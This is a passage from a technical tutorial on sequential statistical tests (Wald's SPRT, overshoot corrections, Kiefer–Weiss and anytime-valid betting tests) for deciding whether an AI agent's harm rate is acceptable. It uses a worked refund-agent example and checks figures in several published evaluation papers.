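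$$p = \frac{1-\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{h}}{\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{h}-\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{h}}$$

For example, h = 0.5 gives a harm rate of 1.62% and an 81% chance of passing. Repeating this for a few values of h traces the whole curve.

Wald's equation then gives the expected number of trials at any harm rate:

$$E_p[N] \approx \frac{L(p)\ln B + (1-L(p))\ln A}{p \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}}$$

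The drift is zero at one harm rate (2.5% in the running example), where both formulas give 0/0. At that rate, the chance of passing is ln A/(ln A − ln B), and the expected number of trials is −(ln A)(ln B) divided by the average squared change in the sum per trial.

| True harm rate | h | Chance of passing | Expected trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.64 | 99.2% | 88 |
| 1% | 1 | 95% | 107 |
| 2% | 0.27 | 69% | 134 |
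| 2.5% | 0 | 50% | 131 |
| 3% | −0.24 | 33% | 118 |
| 5% | −1 | 5% | 64 |
| 10% | −2.51 | 0.1% | 24 |

At rates of 2% and 3%, the chances of passing are close to the fixed plan's 70% and 37%. The campaign is longest, at about 134 trials on average, for a system with a rate slightly above 2%. The test therefore uses the most trials on systems for which the evaluator has already decided that either verdict is tolerable.

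Lehmann also proves that the chance of failing never falls as the harm rate rises. So a test that keeps false fails within their limit at a harm rate of 1% also does so at every lower harm rate, and a test that keeps false passes within their limit at a harm rate of 5% also does so at every higher one.

### Why no other test does better at the two design rates

Wald devised the test in April 1943 and argued that it was efficient, but according to *Testing randomness* (2019), his argument ignored overshoot. *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) gave a full proof that no other test, sequential or fixed, has a lower expected number of trials at p0 or at p1 if its two error rates are no higher. It is surprising that a single test is best at both rates, because a test that is faster in one situation is usually slower in another.

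Lehmann gives a proof that begins with a different problem, which is to minimise the expected total cost of errors and trials. The evaluator assigns a cost to a false fail, a false pass and a single trial, and starts with some probability that the system is acceptable. After each trial, the evaluator updates this probability and decides whether another trial is worth its cost. Past costs can't be recovered and the supply of future trials is the same as before, so the decision depends only on the current probability. The best policy is to continue while that probability lies between two fixed limits. Because the starting probability is also fixed, this is the same as continuing while the likelihood ratio lies between two fixed limits, which is Wald's test.

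The second half of the proof shows the converse, that for any pair of Wald boundaries and any starting probability, we can assign losses to trials and errors that make those boundaries the best policy. Consider another test with error rates no higher than those of Wald's test. Its expected loss from errors is no higher, but its expected total loss can't be lower, because Wald's test is the best policy. It must therefore use at least as many trials on average, where the average over acceptable and unacceptable systems is weighted by the starting probability. This holds for every starting probability. Letting that probability approach 1 shows that the other test can't use fewer trials on average for acceptable systems, and letting it approach 0 shows the same for unacceptable ones.

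Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma (2025) give a more elementary proof, for a coin that lands heads with probability ½ + ε or ½ − ε, in *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio*. They draw each possible test as a pattern of stopping points on a grid of heads and tails. They then change the pattern a few points at a time, without raising the combined penalty for errors and tosses, until only two parallel lines remain. Their result is narrower than the 1948 theorem because it covers only the sum of the two error rates and the sum of the two expected lengths, whereas the running example has unequal error rates of 1% and 5%.

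Wald also found a lower limit on the expected number of trials, which has the same form as his formula for the expected length and is restated in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026). For any test, the average likelihood ratio among campaigns on an acceptable system that end in a fail is exactly (1 − β)/α. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so the average sum in those campaigns is at most ln((1 − β)/α). The same reasoning gives an upper limit for campaigns that end in a pass. Dividing the resulting limit on the overall average sum by the negative drift gives the lower limit on the expected number of trials. No test that keeps both error rates at or below 5% can therefore average fewer than 107 trials at a harm rate of 1%, or fewer than 64 at 5%. Wald's test would reach the limit for its actual error rates if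 the sum always finished at the same point beyond each boundary. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* shows that the remaining gap measures how much the overshoot varies.

The optimality theorem assumes independent trials and applies only to averages at the two design rates. If the true rate is between them, Wald's test can need more trials on average than a fixed plan. Lehmann gives an example with design rates of 40% and 60% and both error rates at 0.5%. The fixed plan needs 160 trials, but Wald's test averages 170 if the true rate is 50%. This doesn't happen in the running example, where Wald's test averages at most 134 trials and the fixed plan takes 181.

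### How much the test saves

Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculated the savings for an idealised case, Brownian motion, in which evidence arrives continuously and the sum stops exactly on a boundary. A test on separate trials comes close to this case when each trial contributes little evidence. If the two error rates are equal, the sequential test is on average at least 36% and at most 75% shorter than the fixed one, and the saving grows as the error rates fall:

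| Each error rate | Average saving |
|---|---|
| 20% | 41% |
| 10% | 46% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 1% | 58% |
| 0.1% | 64% |

The upper end of the range has little practical importance. Even a 70% saving requires error rates of about 2 in 10 million.

In the running example, the sequential test saves 41% of trials for an acceptable system and 65% for an unacceptable one. The table's figure of 51% falls between them because it is based on Brownian motion, which drifts equally fast under both hypotheses. In the example, the sum falls more slowly for an acceptable system than it rises for an unacceptable one. Lehmann reports a more balanced case, with design rates of 5% and 17%, a false-fail rate of 5% and a false-pass rate of 10%. The fixed plan takes 57 trials, while the sequential test averages about 31 at the 5% design rate and 30 at the 17% rate.

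Unequal error rates can reduce the benefit. Doerks and colleagues show that if both rates are very small but differ greatly, the saving under the slower hypothesis can almost disappear. A milder version of this affects safety tests, where the evaluator often wants a lower false-pass rate. Reducing that rate to 1% in the running example adds trials almost entirely for acceptable systems. The lower boundary moves to −4.554, so a pass takes at least 111 clean trials instead of 72, while the upper boundary hardly changes. An acceptable system now needs 169 trials on average, 35% fewer than the 259 of the corresponding fixed plan, and an unacceptable one needs 70, which is 73% fewer.

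### Checking a published plan

These formulas can also be used to check other people's figures. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a tool that tests whether an AI agent has become worse after a change to its prompt, tools or model. One example uses Wald's test to distinguish a pass rate of 90% from one of 80%, with α = 5% and β = 10%. The paper gives the expected number of trials as about 52 for an agent at 90% and 34 for one at 80%, compared with 109 for a fixed plan.

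We can check this by counting each failed task as a harmful trial, so that p0 is 10% and p1 is 20%. A failure adds 0.693 to the sum and a success subtracts 0.118. The boundaries are 2.890 and −2.251.

| | Agent at 90% | Agent at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Average final sum | −1.994 | 2.376 |
| Drift per trial | −0.0367 | 0.0444 |
| Expected trials by the formula | 54.4 | 53.5 |
| Expected trials in the example | 52 | 34 |

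The two expected lengths are almost equal because the good agent's sum has less far to go but moves more slowly.

Bhardwaj defines the standard test of one agent against two fixed pass rates, with the usual boundaries, so the discrepancy can't be explained by a different kind of test, such as one that compares two versions of an agent directly. The paper's formulas give an average of 54 trials in both cases once a sign error in the first formula is corrected, so the example's figures are wrong. By Wald's lower limit, no sequential test with these error rates could average 52 and 34 trials at these pass rates. An average of 34 would be about right for an agent that passes only 75% of its tasks.

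The fixed plan in the example has a similar problem. With the example's inputs, the paper's formula gives 190 trials instead of the example's 109, because it includes a factor of two meant for comparing two samples. But 109 is about right for testing one agent against a threshold. Compared with 109 trials, the sequential test saves about half in both cases, instead of the 52% and 69% in the example.

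Bhardwaj also reports an experiment in which the sequential test took 22 trials instead of 100 in every repetition. Every agent passed every trial, so the test always reached the lower boundary at the same point, which is the earliest it can pass an agent. Wald's rule also requires 22 trials for a flawless agent when the two pass rates are 100% and 90%. With rates of 90% and 80%, the shortest pass takes 20 trials, but an agent that really passes 90% of its tasks needs about 54 on average. Because no agent's pass rate fell, the experiment also couldn't show how often the test would miss a real decline.

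## How accurate the formulas are when scores are correct

### Overshoot at the two boundaries

The formulas for the error rates and the expected number of trials ignore overshoot. When harms are rare, overshoot is much larger at the upper boundary than at the lower one.

A clean trial lowers the sum by only 0.041, so a passing campaign ends at most 0.041 below the lower boundary of −2.944. In the running example, every pass ends at about −2.97. A harmful trial raises the sum by 1.609, which is more than half the distance from zero to the upper boundary. If the refund agent pays out wrongly at trials 1 and 9, the sum after trial 9 is 2.930, just short of the 2.944 needed to fail the agent. A third wrong payout at trial 10 raises the sum to 4.54, which means the results are about 94 times as likely at a harm rate of 5% as at 1%. A ratio of 19 would have been enough to fail the agent.

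For a system with a 5% harm rate, failing campaigns end at 3.58 on average, an overshoot of 0.63. Passing campaigns overshoot by about 0.03.

Overshoot lowers the error rates because the test collects more evidence than it needs. If every failing campaign stopped at a likelihood ratio of exactly 19, the false-fail rate would be 95%/19 = 5%. The relevant average of the actual ratios is their harmonic mean, about 33, so the false-fail rate is 95%/33 = 2.9%. Passing campaigns stop at about 1/19.5, barely past the planned 1/19, so the false-pass rate stays at 5.0%.

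### Exact values from a trial-by-trial calculation

Since each trial has only two outcomes, a short program can calculate these figures without simulation. Let rₙ(d) be the probability that a campaign is still undecided after n trials and has had d harmful ones. There are two ways to have d harmful trials after the next trial. Either there were d − 1 and the new trial is harmful, or there were already d and the new trial is clean:

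$$r_{n+1}(d) = p\,r_n(d-1) + (1-p)\,r_n(d)$$

If d harmful trials at trial n + 1 would end the campaign, the program adds this probability to the total for fails or passes and sets rₙ₊₁(d) to zero. It starts with r₀(0) = 1 and continues until the probability that the campaign is still undecided is close to zero. Causey (1985) describes this method in *Exact Calculations for Sequential Tests Based on Bernoulli Trials*, a report for the US Census Bureau, and stops when that probability is less than 1 in 100,000.

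For a system with a 1% harm rate, the first stages of the running example look like this:

| After trial | Undecided, 0 harmful | Undecided, 1 harmful | Undecided, 2 harmful | Undecided, 3 harmful | Failed so far | Passed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92.3% | 7.5% | – | – | 0.3% | – |
| 48 | 61.7% | 29.9% | 6.9% | – | 1.4% | – |
| 72 | – | 35.3% | 12.5% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 48.5% |

Running the calculation to the end at three harm rates gives:

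| True harm rate | Chance of passing, formula | Chance of passing, exact | Expected trials, formula | Expected trials, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 97.1% | 107 | 113 |
| 2.5% | 50% | 54% | 131 | 158 |
| 5% | 5% | 5.0% | 64 | 79 |

The formula underestimates the average number of trials by about 5% for an acceptable system and almost 20% for an unacceptable one. Wald's equation is exact for the true average of the final sum, but the formula uses an average that ignores overshoot. For an unacceptable system the true average is 3.25 instead of 2.65, and dividing 3.25 by the drift of 0.0413 gives 79 trials. At $200 a trial, the evaluator should budget about $15,700 for such a system instead of $12,800.

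Causey found a similar imbalance when testing 1% against 7%. With both error rates set at 5%, the real rates were 2.79% and 4.86%.

### Correcting the boundaries

The statistician David Siegmund developed a correction for overshoot. It treats each boundary as if it were further out by the average overshoot, then moves the real boundary inwards by the same amount. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, the average overshoot is about 0.583 times the standard deviation of one step of the sum.

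In *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime*, Stepanov and Novikov (2026) simulated tests of a mean of 0 against a mean of 0.5 on normal data with a standard deviation of 1, running 20,000 campaigns at each true mean. Wald's boundaries of ±2.944, designed for error rates of 5%, gave about 3.8%. The campaigns took 24 trials on average at either mean, while Wald's formula gives 21. One step of the sum has a standard deviation of 0.5 here, so Siegmund's correction places the boundaries at an effective distance of 2.944 + 0.583 × 0.5 = 3.236. With this value, Wald's formulas give an error rate of 3.8% and 24 trials, the same as the simulation.

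The 0.583 figure doesn't apply to rare harms. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) warn in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that it holds only for normal data and that other distributions need their own adjustments. In the running example, one step has a standard deviation of 0.36 at a harm rate of 5%, so the correction would move both boundaries inwards by 0.21. The lower boundary has almost no overshoot to correct, and moving it would let a system pass after 67 clean trials instead of 72 and raise the false-pass rate to about 6%.

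The two boundaries therefore need separate corrections, and the difference grows as the event becomes rarer. Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021), in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem*, searched numerically for boundaries that bring both real error rates to 5%. The last row gives the corresponding result for the running example:

| Design rates | Lower boundary | Upper boundary |
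|---|---|---|
| Wald's formula, any rates | −2.94 | 2.94 |
| 40% and 50% | −2.86 | 2.85 |
| 20% and 30% | −2.88 | 2.78 |
| 10% and 20% | −2.88 | 2.70 |
| 5% and 15% | −2.90 | 2.59 |
| 1% and 5% | −2.94 | 2.47 |

With an upper boundary of 2.47, the test in the running example fails a system once the results are about 12 times as likely at 5% as at 1%. Only the failing column of the hand-counting rule changes. The system now fails on a second harmful trial by trial 20, a third by trial 60, a fourth by trial 100, and so on in steps of 40, instead of by trials 8, 48 and 88. Both error rates are 4.9%, and the expected number of trials falls to 108 for an acceptable system and 66 for an unacceptable one.

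This correction saves about 12 trials on each unacceptable system, but more acceptable systems fail. The false-pass rate is about the same with or without it. A developer who wants to avoid needless delays may prefer to keep Wald's boundaries, under which only 2.9% of acceptable systems fail.

Some evaluators need a guarantee that neither error rate exceeds its limit, without running the exact calculation. Wald's boundaries fall slightly short of this because they guarantee only that each rate is at most 5.3%. Fischer and Ramdas point out that both limits hold if the test stops at likelihood ratios of 1/α and β, which here are 20 and 1/20. In the running example, this change only moves the first possible pass from trial 72 to trial 73 and the deadline for failing on two harmful trials from trial 8 to trial 7.

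They also propose a way to recover the evidence that overshoot wastes. Suppose the test fails a system at a ratio of 20 and the current ratio is 10. A harmful trial would multiply it by 5 and take it to 50, but 20 is enough. Their method counts the harmful trial as reaching only 20 and makes up for this by treating clean trials more leniently. The ratio must stay the same on average for an acceptable system, so the multiplier c for a clean trial has to satisfy

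$$0.01 \times 20 + 0.99 \times 10\,c = 10$$

which gives c = 0.990 instead of the usual 0.960. A clean trial then lowers the ratio by 1% instead of 4%, and the test reaches a fail sooner. In simulations with normal data and a test that could only reject, the method saved between 3.4% and 11.8% of the trials. Fischer and Ramdas recommend exact boundaries where they are known, as in the running example. Their own method is more useful where the exact calculation is impractical, for example when the design of later trials depends on earlier results.

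### When no correction can help

Wald's lower limit on the expected number of trials needs no correction for overshoot. With error rates of 5%, the limit is 107 trials when the harm rate is 1% and 64 when it is 5%. The corrected test takes 108 and 66 trials on average, so it has almost no room for improvement. An evaluator can use the limit to check whether a plan is feasible before choosing a stopping rule.

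*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) makes this calculation for a simulated task in which robots work together. The unwanted event is a command that brings the robots too close to each other, and the reference rate is 45%. Suppose the evaluator wants a 95% chance of certifying a system with that rate, and at most a 0.625% chance of certifying one with a rate of 46%. By Wald's limit, the average final sum must then be at least 4.62 in favour of the lower rate. Each trial contributes about 0.0002 on average, so the test needs about 22,942 trials on average, but the evaluation had 40.

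No choice of boundaries can close such a gap. Under the limit, a test that averages 40 trials with the same error rates can distinguish 45% only from rates of about 68% or more. The evaluator has to accept design rates that are further apart, higher error rates or a much larger budget.

### Harm rates between the two design rates

The formula for the expected number of trials is least accurate where campaigns are longest. At a harm rate of 2.5%, it gives 131 trials in the running example, but the exact average is 158. The drift is almost zero at this rate, so the sum moves up and down until it crosses a boundary by chance. The number of trials this takes depends roughly on the square of the distance to the boundary, so a small overshoot makes a large difference.

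A single campaign can also last much longer than the average. After about 150 trials, an undecided campaign on such a system has a 72% chance of still being undecided 40 trials later, and if it is, the chance is the same for the next 40. The earlier trials bring the campaign no closer to an end, because the harmful and clean results have largely cancelled out. One campaign in 20 therefore lasts more than about 395 trials, and one in 100 more than about 590. At $200 a trial, 590 trials cost $118,000, compared with $36,200 for the fixed plan.

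In *Fading Boundaries*, Fauß and Poor (2020) explain why this delay matters even though the verdict on such a system is close to a coin flip. A test that works well under normal conditions can become very slow when the true rate matches neither design rate, perhaps because something has broken and needs a quick response. The final sum always ends near one of the boundaries, so only the length of the campaign suggests that the system lies between the two rates. The delay is less dangerous for a release decision, but the evaluator doesn't know the true harm rate beforehand and has to budget for a possible delay.

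#### The Kiefer–Weiss problem

A test's expected number of trials depends on the harm rate and peaks at some rate. In 1957 the statisticians Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss asked which test has the lowest peak among all tests that meet the two error limits. Wald's test minimizes the expected number of trials at the two design rates, but it generally doesn't have the lowest peak.

Novikov and colleagues solve the problem numerically for trials with two outcomes. They choose a harm rate between the two design rates and assign each kind of error a penalty, measured in trials. The program then works backwards from the last trial the test could need. For each possible number of harmful trials, it chooses to pass the system, fail it or run another trial, whichever gives the lowest expected total of penalties and further trials. They adjust the penalties until the error rates match their targets, and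 adjust the chosen harm rate until it is the one at which the test takes longest.

In the resulting test, the limits for passing and failing move towards each other as the campaign continues, until they meet. For design rates of 5% and 15% and error rates of 5%, the optimal test takes longest at a true rate of 8.2%. At that rate, the three kinds of test compare as follows:

| Test | Average trials | 99% of campaigns end within | Longest possible campaign |
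|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| Wald's test, corrected boundaries | 72 | 269 | no limit |
| Kiefer–Weiss test | 65 | 134 | 182 |

The difference grows as the error limits get stricter. If both error rates are 0.1%, Wald's test averages 388 trials at its difficult middle rates, compared with 322 for the fixed plan and 246 for the Kiefer–Weiss test. One in 100 campaigns using Wald's test then takes more than about 1,500 trials.

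Campaigns at the design rates are somewhat longer with the Kiefer–Weiss test than with Wald's test. Novikov and Farkhshatov (2022), in *Design and performance evaluation in Kiefer-Weiss problems*, compared the two tests for design rates of 5% and 8%, with results arriving in groups of three trials. The Kiefer–Weiss test averaged 133 groups at 5% and 116 at 8%, about 5% more than the 127 and 110 of Wald's test. However, 99% of the most difficult campaigns ended within 369 groups with the Kiefer–Weiss test, compared with 748 with Wald's.

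#### Two tests at once

The statistician Gary Lorden proposed the *2-SPRT*, which comes close to the Kiefer–Weiss solution without the backward calculation. It runs two one-sided tests on the same results, each comparing one of the design rates with a third harm rate between them, such as 2.5% in the running example. The system fails once the results favour 2.5% strongly enough over 1%, and passes once they favour 2.5% strongly enough over 5%. One of the tests must eventually finish because, whatever share of trials is harmful, 2.5% will come to fit the results much better than at least one of the design rates.

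If each test stops at a ratio of 20 to 1, neither error rate can exceed 5%, and no campaign in the running example lasts more than 365 trials. However, a system with no harmful trials needs 116 trials to pass, compared with 72 under Wald's rule.

These boundaries are stricter than necessary, as the simulation by Stepanov and Novikov shows. They also ran two versions of the 2-SPRT on their normal data, one with the guaranteed boundaries and one with boundaries lowered until its real error rates matched those of Wald's test:

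| Test | Real error rates | Average trials at either design mean | Average trials at the midpoint | Longest campaign at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's test | 3.8% | 24 | 42.4 | 384 |
| 2-SPRT, guaranteed boundaries | about 2.2% | 33 | 48.2 | 93 |
| 2-SPRT, matched boundaries | about 3.6% | 27 | 37.1 | 77 |

With the guaranteed boundaries, the 2-SPRT needs more trials on average than Wald's test, even at the midpoint, where it should do better. With matched boundaries, it needs about five fewer trials on average at the midpoint and about three more at the design means. Its largest benefit is that its longest campaign is only a fifth as long as that of Wald's test.

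For rare harms, the 2-SPRT can save even fewer trials on average compared with Wald's test. Causey adjusted both tests to have real error rates of 5% for design rates of 1% and 7%. At a true rate of 2%, the 2-SPRT then averaged 71 trials and Wald's test averaged 73. At a true rate of 1%, the 2-SPRT averaged 67 and Wald's test averaged 62. An evaluator of rare harms would therefore choose the 2-SPRT mainly because it caps the number of trials.

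### Checking in batches and setting a cap

Evaluators often run trials in parallel and receive the labels in batches. Stepanov and Novikov distinguish two ways of handling a batch. The evaluator can apply the stopping rule after each label in order and ignore every label after the one that triggers a stop. This leaves the test unchanged, although the evaluator has already paid for the rest of the batch. Alternatively, the evaluator can look only at the total when the batch ends. This is a *group-sequential* design, a different test with its own error rates and expected length.

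Suppose the running example uses batches of 20, and two of the first eight trials are harmful and the next 12 are clean. An evaluator who reads the labels in order fails the system at the second harmful trial, but one who looks only at the total continues, because two harmful trials out of 20 aren't enough to fail it. A system with no harmful trials passes at trial 72 under the first method and at trial 80 under the second. Looking only at the totals therefore makes both kinds of error less common but the campaign longer. Reading in order requires a fixed order, such as the order in which the trials were scheduled, so that the evaluator can't rearrange the labels to get a preferred verdict.

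A cap on the number of trials can have the opposite effect on the error rates. Wald suggested one, and Fauß and Poor say that capped tests are the usual choice in practice and that the standard boundaries need almost no change unless the cap is very low. The evaluator must also decide beforehand how to treat a campaign that reaches the cap without a verdict.

The exact calculation handles all these variants, because each one changes only which counts end the campaign. With Wald's boundaries, the results for the running example are:

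| Version of the test | False-fail rate | False-pass rate | Trials paid for at 1% | Trials paid for at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trial at a time, no cap | 2.9% | 5.0% | 113 | 79 |
| Batches of 20, labels read in order | 2.9% | 5.0% | 121 | 89 |
| Batches of 20, totals only | 2.1% | 3.6% | 128 | 96 |
| Cap of 181, pass with at most 4 harmful | 4.3% | 6.8% | 105 | 74 |
| Cap of 272, fail if undecided | 4.8% | 4.9% | 111 | 78 |

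Capping the combined test at 181 trials, with a limit of four harmful ones, matches the fixed plan but gives a false-pass rate of 6.8%, well above the planned 5%. The rate exceeds 5% because an unacceptable system can pass in two ways. It crosses the lower boundary early 4.3% of the time, and another 2.5% of the time it is still undecided at trial 181 with at most four harmful trials.

The evaluator could keep the cap of 181 and report campaigns that reach it without a verdict as undecided. This would not raise either error rate, but 13% of campaigns would end undecided at a harm rate of 1%, 32% at 2.5%, and 8% at 5%.

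If the evaluator needs a verdict every time, failing every system still undecided at trial 272 is a better rule. It adds no false passes and raises the false-fail rate only from 2.9% to 4.8%, which is still within the limit because overshoot had kept the original rate well below it. At $200 a trial, no campaign can then cost more than $54,400.

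## Other stopping rules and when to prefer them

Wald's test works best when the evaluator can score each trial before starting the next and keeps to the boundaries. Some evaluators get their labels only when human raters finish a batch. Others don't know how long their budget will last, or want to measure a harm rate instead of testing it against a limit. For these cases there are other stopping rules, which differ in what they guarantee and what they cost:

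| Rule | What it guarantees | What the evaluator fixes in advance | Average trials at 1% / 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's test | Both error rates | Both design rates and both boundaries | 113 / 79, no maximum |
| Group-sequential design with three looks | Both error rates | The looks and the limits at each look | 126–145 / about 115, at most 186–225 |
| Anytime-valid test | The chance of ever wrongly rejecting a harm rate, whenever the campaign stops | The harm rates, the error limits and how to set each bet | About one more than Wald's test |
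| Precision-based stopping | The width of an interval, but no error rates | The width | About 95 / 456 for ±2 points |

### Looking at planned times

A group-sequential design, like the batches of 20 checked only by their totals, fixes when the evaluator will look at the results and which counts will end the campaign at each look. As in McPherson's correction, each look needs a stricter threshold than 5%. In 1977 Stuart Pocock proposed using the same threshold every time. In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed making it very hard to stop early and relaxing the threshold as data accumulate. For five equally spaced looks at normally distributed data, these significance levels keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%:

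| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.58% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.58% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 1.58% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.58% | 4.1% |

Pocock's design stops sooner than the O'Brien–Fleming design when the difference is large. But if it runs to the end, it needs about 21% more data than a fixed plan with the same 90% chance of detecting a real difference. The O'Brien–Fleming design needs only about 3% more, because its final test is almost the same as the fixed plan's test.

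The normal distribution is a poor guide for rare harms, since 75 trials of an acceptable system usually contain no harmful trial or just one. The evaluator can use the exact trial-by-trial calculation instead. It gives these two plans for the running example, one in the style of each design:

| | Pocock style | O'Brien–Fleming style |
|---|---|---|
| Looks after trial | 75, 150, 225 | 62, 124, 186 |
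| Pass with at most | 0, 2, 5 harmful | no pass, 1, 4 harmful |
| Fail with at least | 4, 5, 6 harmful | 4, 5, 5 harmful |
| False-fail rate | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| False-pass rate | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| Average trials at 1% | 126 | 145 |
| Average trials at 5% | 116 | 115 |

The second plan never takes more than 186 trials, five more than the fixed plan. The first can take 225 but passes almost half of acceptable systems at trial 75. Both are slower than Wald's test to fail a bad system, because neither can stop before its first look, however badly the system starts.

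The two plans use up their false-pass allowance differently. An unacceptable system has a 2.1%, 1.2% and 1.5% probability of passing at the first plan's three looks, and a 0%, 1.3% and 3.3% probability at the second plan's. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets developed a method called *error spending* for planning how the allowance is used. The evaluator decides in advance how much of it the test may have used by the time a given share of the maximum number of trials is complete, then calculates the limits for each look when it comes. If the allowance grows in proportion to the trials, a look at 40% of the maximum may bring the total used to 2 of the 5 percentage points. A look can therefore be delayed by a late batch of labels without exceeding the allowance, but the evaluator still can't time a look in response to promising results.

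Group-sequential designs suit campaigns with human raters, scheduled review meetings or a firm spending limit. Arviv and colleagues simulated early stopping with Pocock's version, using stored answers from 206 models that handle images and text. They compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the 50 best models. When two models differed by more than 2 points, the test would usually have saved at least 60% of the examples. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark.

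The sequential test separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples, partly because the sequential test could use the full benchmark of about 14,400 examples. The experiment closest to a pass-or-fail campaign discarded a model once its score was clearly below 60 points and otherwise stopped when the score was known to within 2 points. It used 30% of the examples, compared with 50% without the 60-point rule.

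Arviv and colleagues say that a user can in principle stop for any reason without losing the guarantees. With Pocock's design, this is true only at the planned looks, and their method requires users to fix the number of looks beforehand. They did not correct for comparing many pairs, so the 5% false-alarm rate applies to each comparison separately.

### Betting against a harm rate

An *anytime-valid* test needs no schedule at all. It treats testing as a series of bets against a hypothesis, here that the refund agent's harm rate is 1%. The evaluator starts with one unit of imaginary money. Each harmful trial multiplies it by 5, and each clean trial multiplies it by 0.9596. If the harm rate really is 1%, the game is fair:

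$$0.01 \times 5 + 0.99 \times 0.9596 = 1$$

The evaluator rejects the 1% rate once the money reaches 20 units, or 1/α in general. In a fair game, the average amount stays at 1 unit whatever rule the player uses for quitting. If the money could reach 20 units with a probability above 5%, a player who quit at that point would have more than 1 unit on average, which is impossible. This bound, known as *Ville's inequality*, holds however long the campaign runs. The evaluator can therefore stop because the budget has run out, a manager is impatient or the results look good, and the chance of wrongly rejecting the 1% rate is still at most 5%.

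Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, use this method to certify that groups of AI agents are reliable. If y is 1 for the event of interest and 0 otherwise, each trial multiplies the money by

$$1 + \lambda\,(y - p_0)$$

The bet λ may change from trial to trial, but the evaluator must set it before seeing the result. The sequence of amounts is the *wealth process*. For the running example, the bet that matches an unacceptable rate of 5% is

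$$\lambda = \frac{p_1-p_0}{p_0(1-p_0)} = \frac{0.04}{0.0099} = 4.04$$

which gives the multipliers 5 and 0.9596. These are exactly the likelihood ratios that Wald's test multiplies together.

Wald's test is therefore already anytime-valid. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) points this out for the version without a lower boundary. To allow passes too, the evaluator places a second series of bets, against the 5% rate, and passes the system when the money from that series reaches 20. The combined procedure is Wald's test with slightly stricter boundaries, 20 and 1/20. When the two design rates are known, being free to stop at any time adds almost nothing to the required sample size.

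The test needs more trials if the evaluator doesn't know which alternative to bet on. One solution is to divide the starting money equally among four bets, matched to harm rates of 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. The total is never less than a quarter of what the best of the four would have earned with all the starting money. For a system with a harm rate of 5%, making up that factor of four takes about 34 trials.

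Anytime-valid tests also let the evaluator extend a campaign. If the budget runs out with the money at 12 units, a later campaign can start from 12. Brannath and Fischer call each multiplier an *e-value*, a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. They also prove that such tests are formally equivalent to the adaptive designs used in clinical trials, which let researchers change a trial while it is running.

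The equivalence suggests a way to change a fixed plan partway through. Suppose the agent has three harmful results after 100 of the 181 trials. Under the plan, it fails if at least two of the remaining 81 are harmful, which would happen to an acceptable system 19.4% of the time. The evaluator may replace those 81 trials with any design that fails an acceptable system no more often than that. For example, 200 new trials with at most three harmful results allowed would fail an acceptable system 14.2% of the time. This design would reduce the chance of passing an unacceptable system from 8.3% to 0.9%, but would require 119 extra trials.

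### Wald's test under informal stopping

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* also states that neither Wald's test nor a fixed plan remains valid when a team "watches a dashboard and stops when the number looks good". This seems to contradict the preceding discussion. Yet the same paper proves that a wealth process with the matched bet is Wald's likelihood ratio, and that rejecting at 1/α is valid for any stopping time.

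Whether the remark is right depends on what the team does when it stops. If it reports a verdict only when the ratio has reached 20 or 1/20, the error limits hold however informally it decides to stop, and stopping between the boundaries without a verdict doesn't raise the error rates. Even if the team ignored every pass and ran trials forever, the ratio would reach 20 for only about 3% of systems with a harm rate of 1%.

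The guarantee fails if the team uses its own judgement instead of the boundary. If the team passes the agent as soon as any of the fixed plans would have allowed it, the false-pass rate is the 11.7% calculated earlier. The remark is therefore correct about deciding from the observed rate, but wrong about Wald's test.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their method on 8,000 simulated sequences of 500 tasks, in which the agent's true success rate was exactly 80%, the rate the test was designed to reject. Across six bet sizes, the highest share of sequences that ended in a false certificate was 4.7%. They also conclude that a badly chosen bet can multiply the time to certification by 28, from 14.6 tasks to 403.9. But these times come from the same simulations, so they are for agents that were certified by mistake.

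For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the matched bet takes about 82 tasks, ignoring overshoot, and the smallest of the six bets takes about 256. The largest bet, the one with the average of 14.6 tasks, loses 99% of the money at each failure. At least 70% of agents with this success rate would never be certified with it.

Their certificate also stays in force once issued, and in one test it remained valid through 340 consecutive failures. This doesn't raise the false-certificate rate, because later results can't undo a crossing. But the rejected hypothesis is that the chance of success was at most 80% on every task, so the certificate shows only that the chance was higher than 80% at some point. A changing system therefore needs a new test for each version.

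The method lets evaluators stop at any time and allows trials to depend on one another, but the chance of harm in the next trial, given everything seen so far, must not exceed p0. Repeated scripts break this condition. Suppose one fraud script in 100 always works, the others never do, and each runs ten times in a row. An evaluator who keeps testing would wrongly reject the 1% rate more than a quarter of the time.

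### Choosing the next case from the last result

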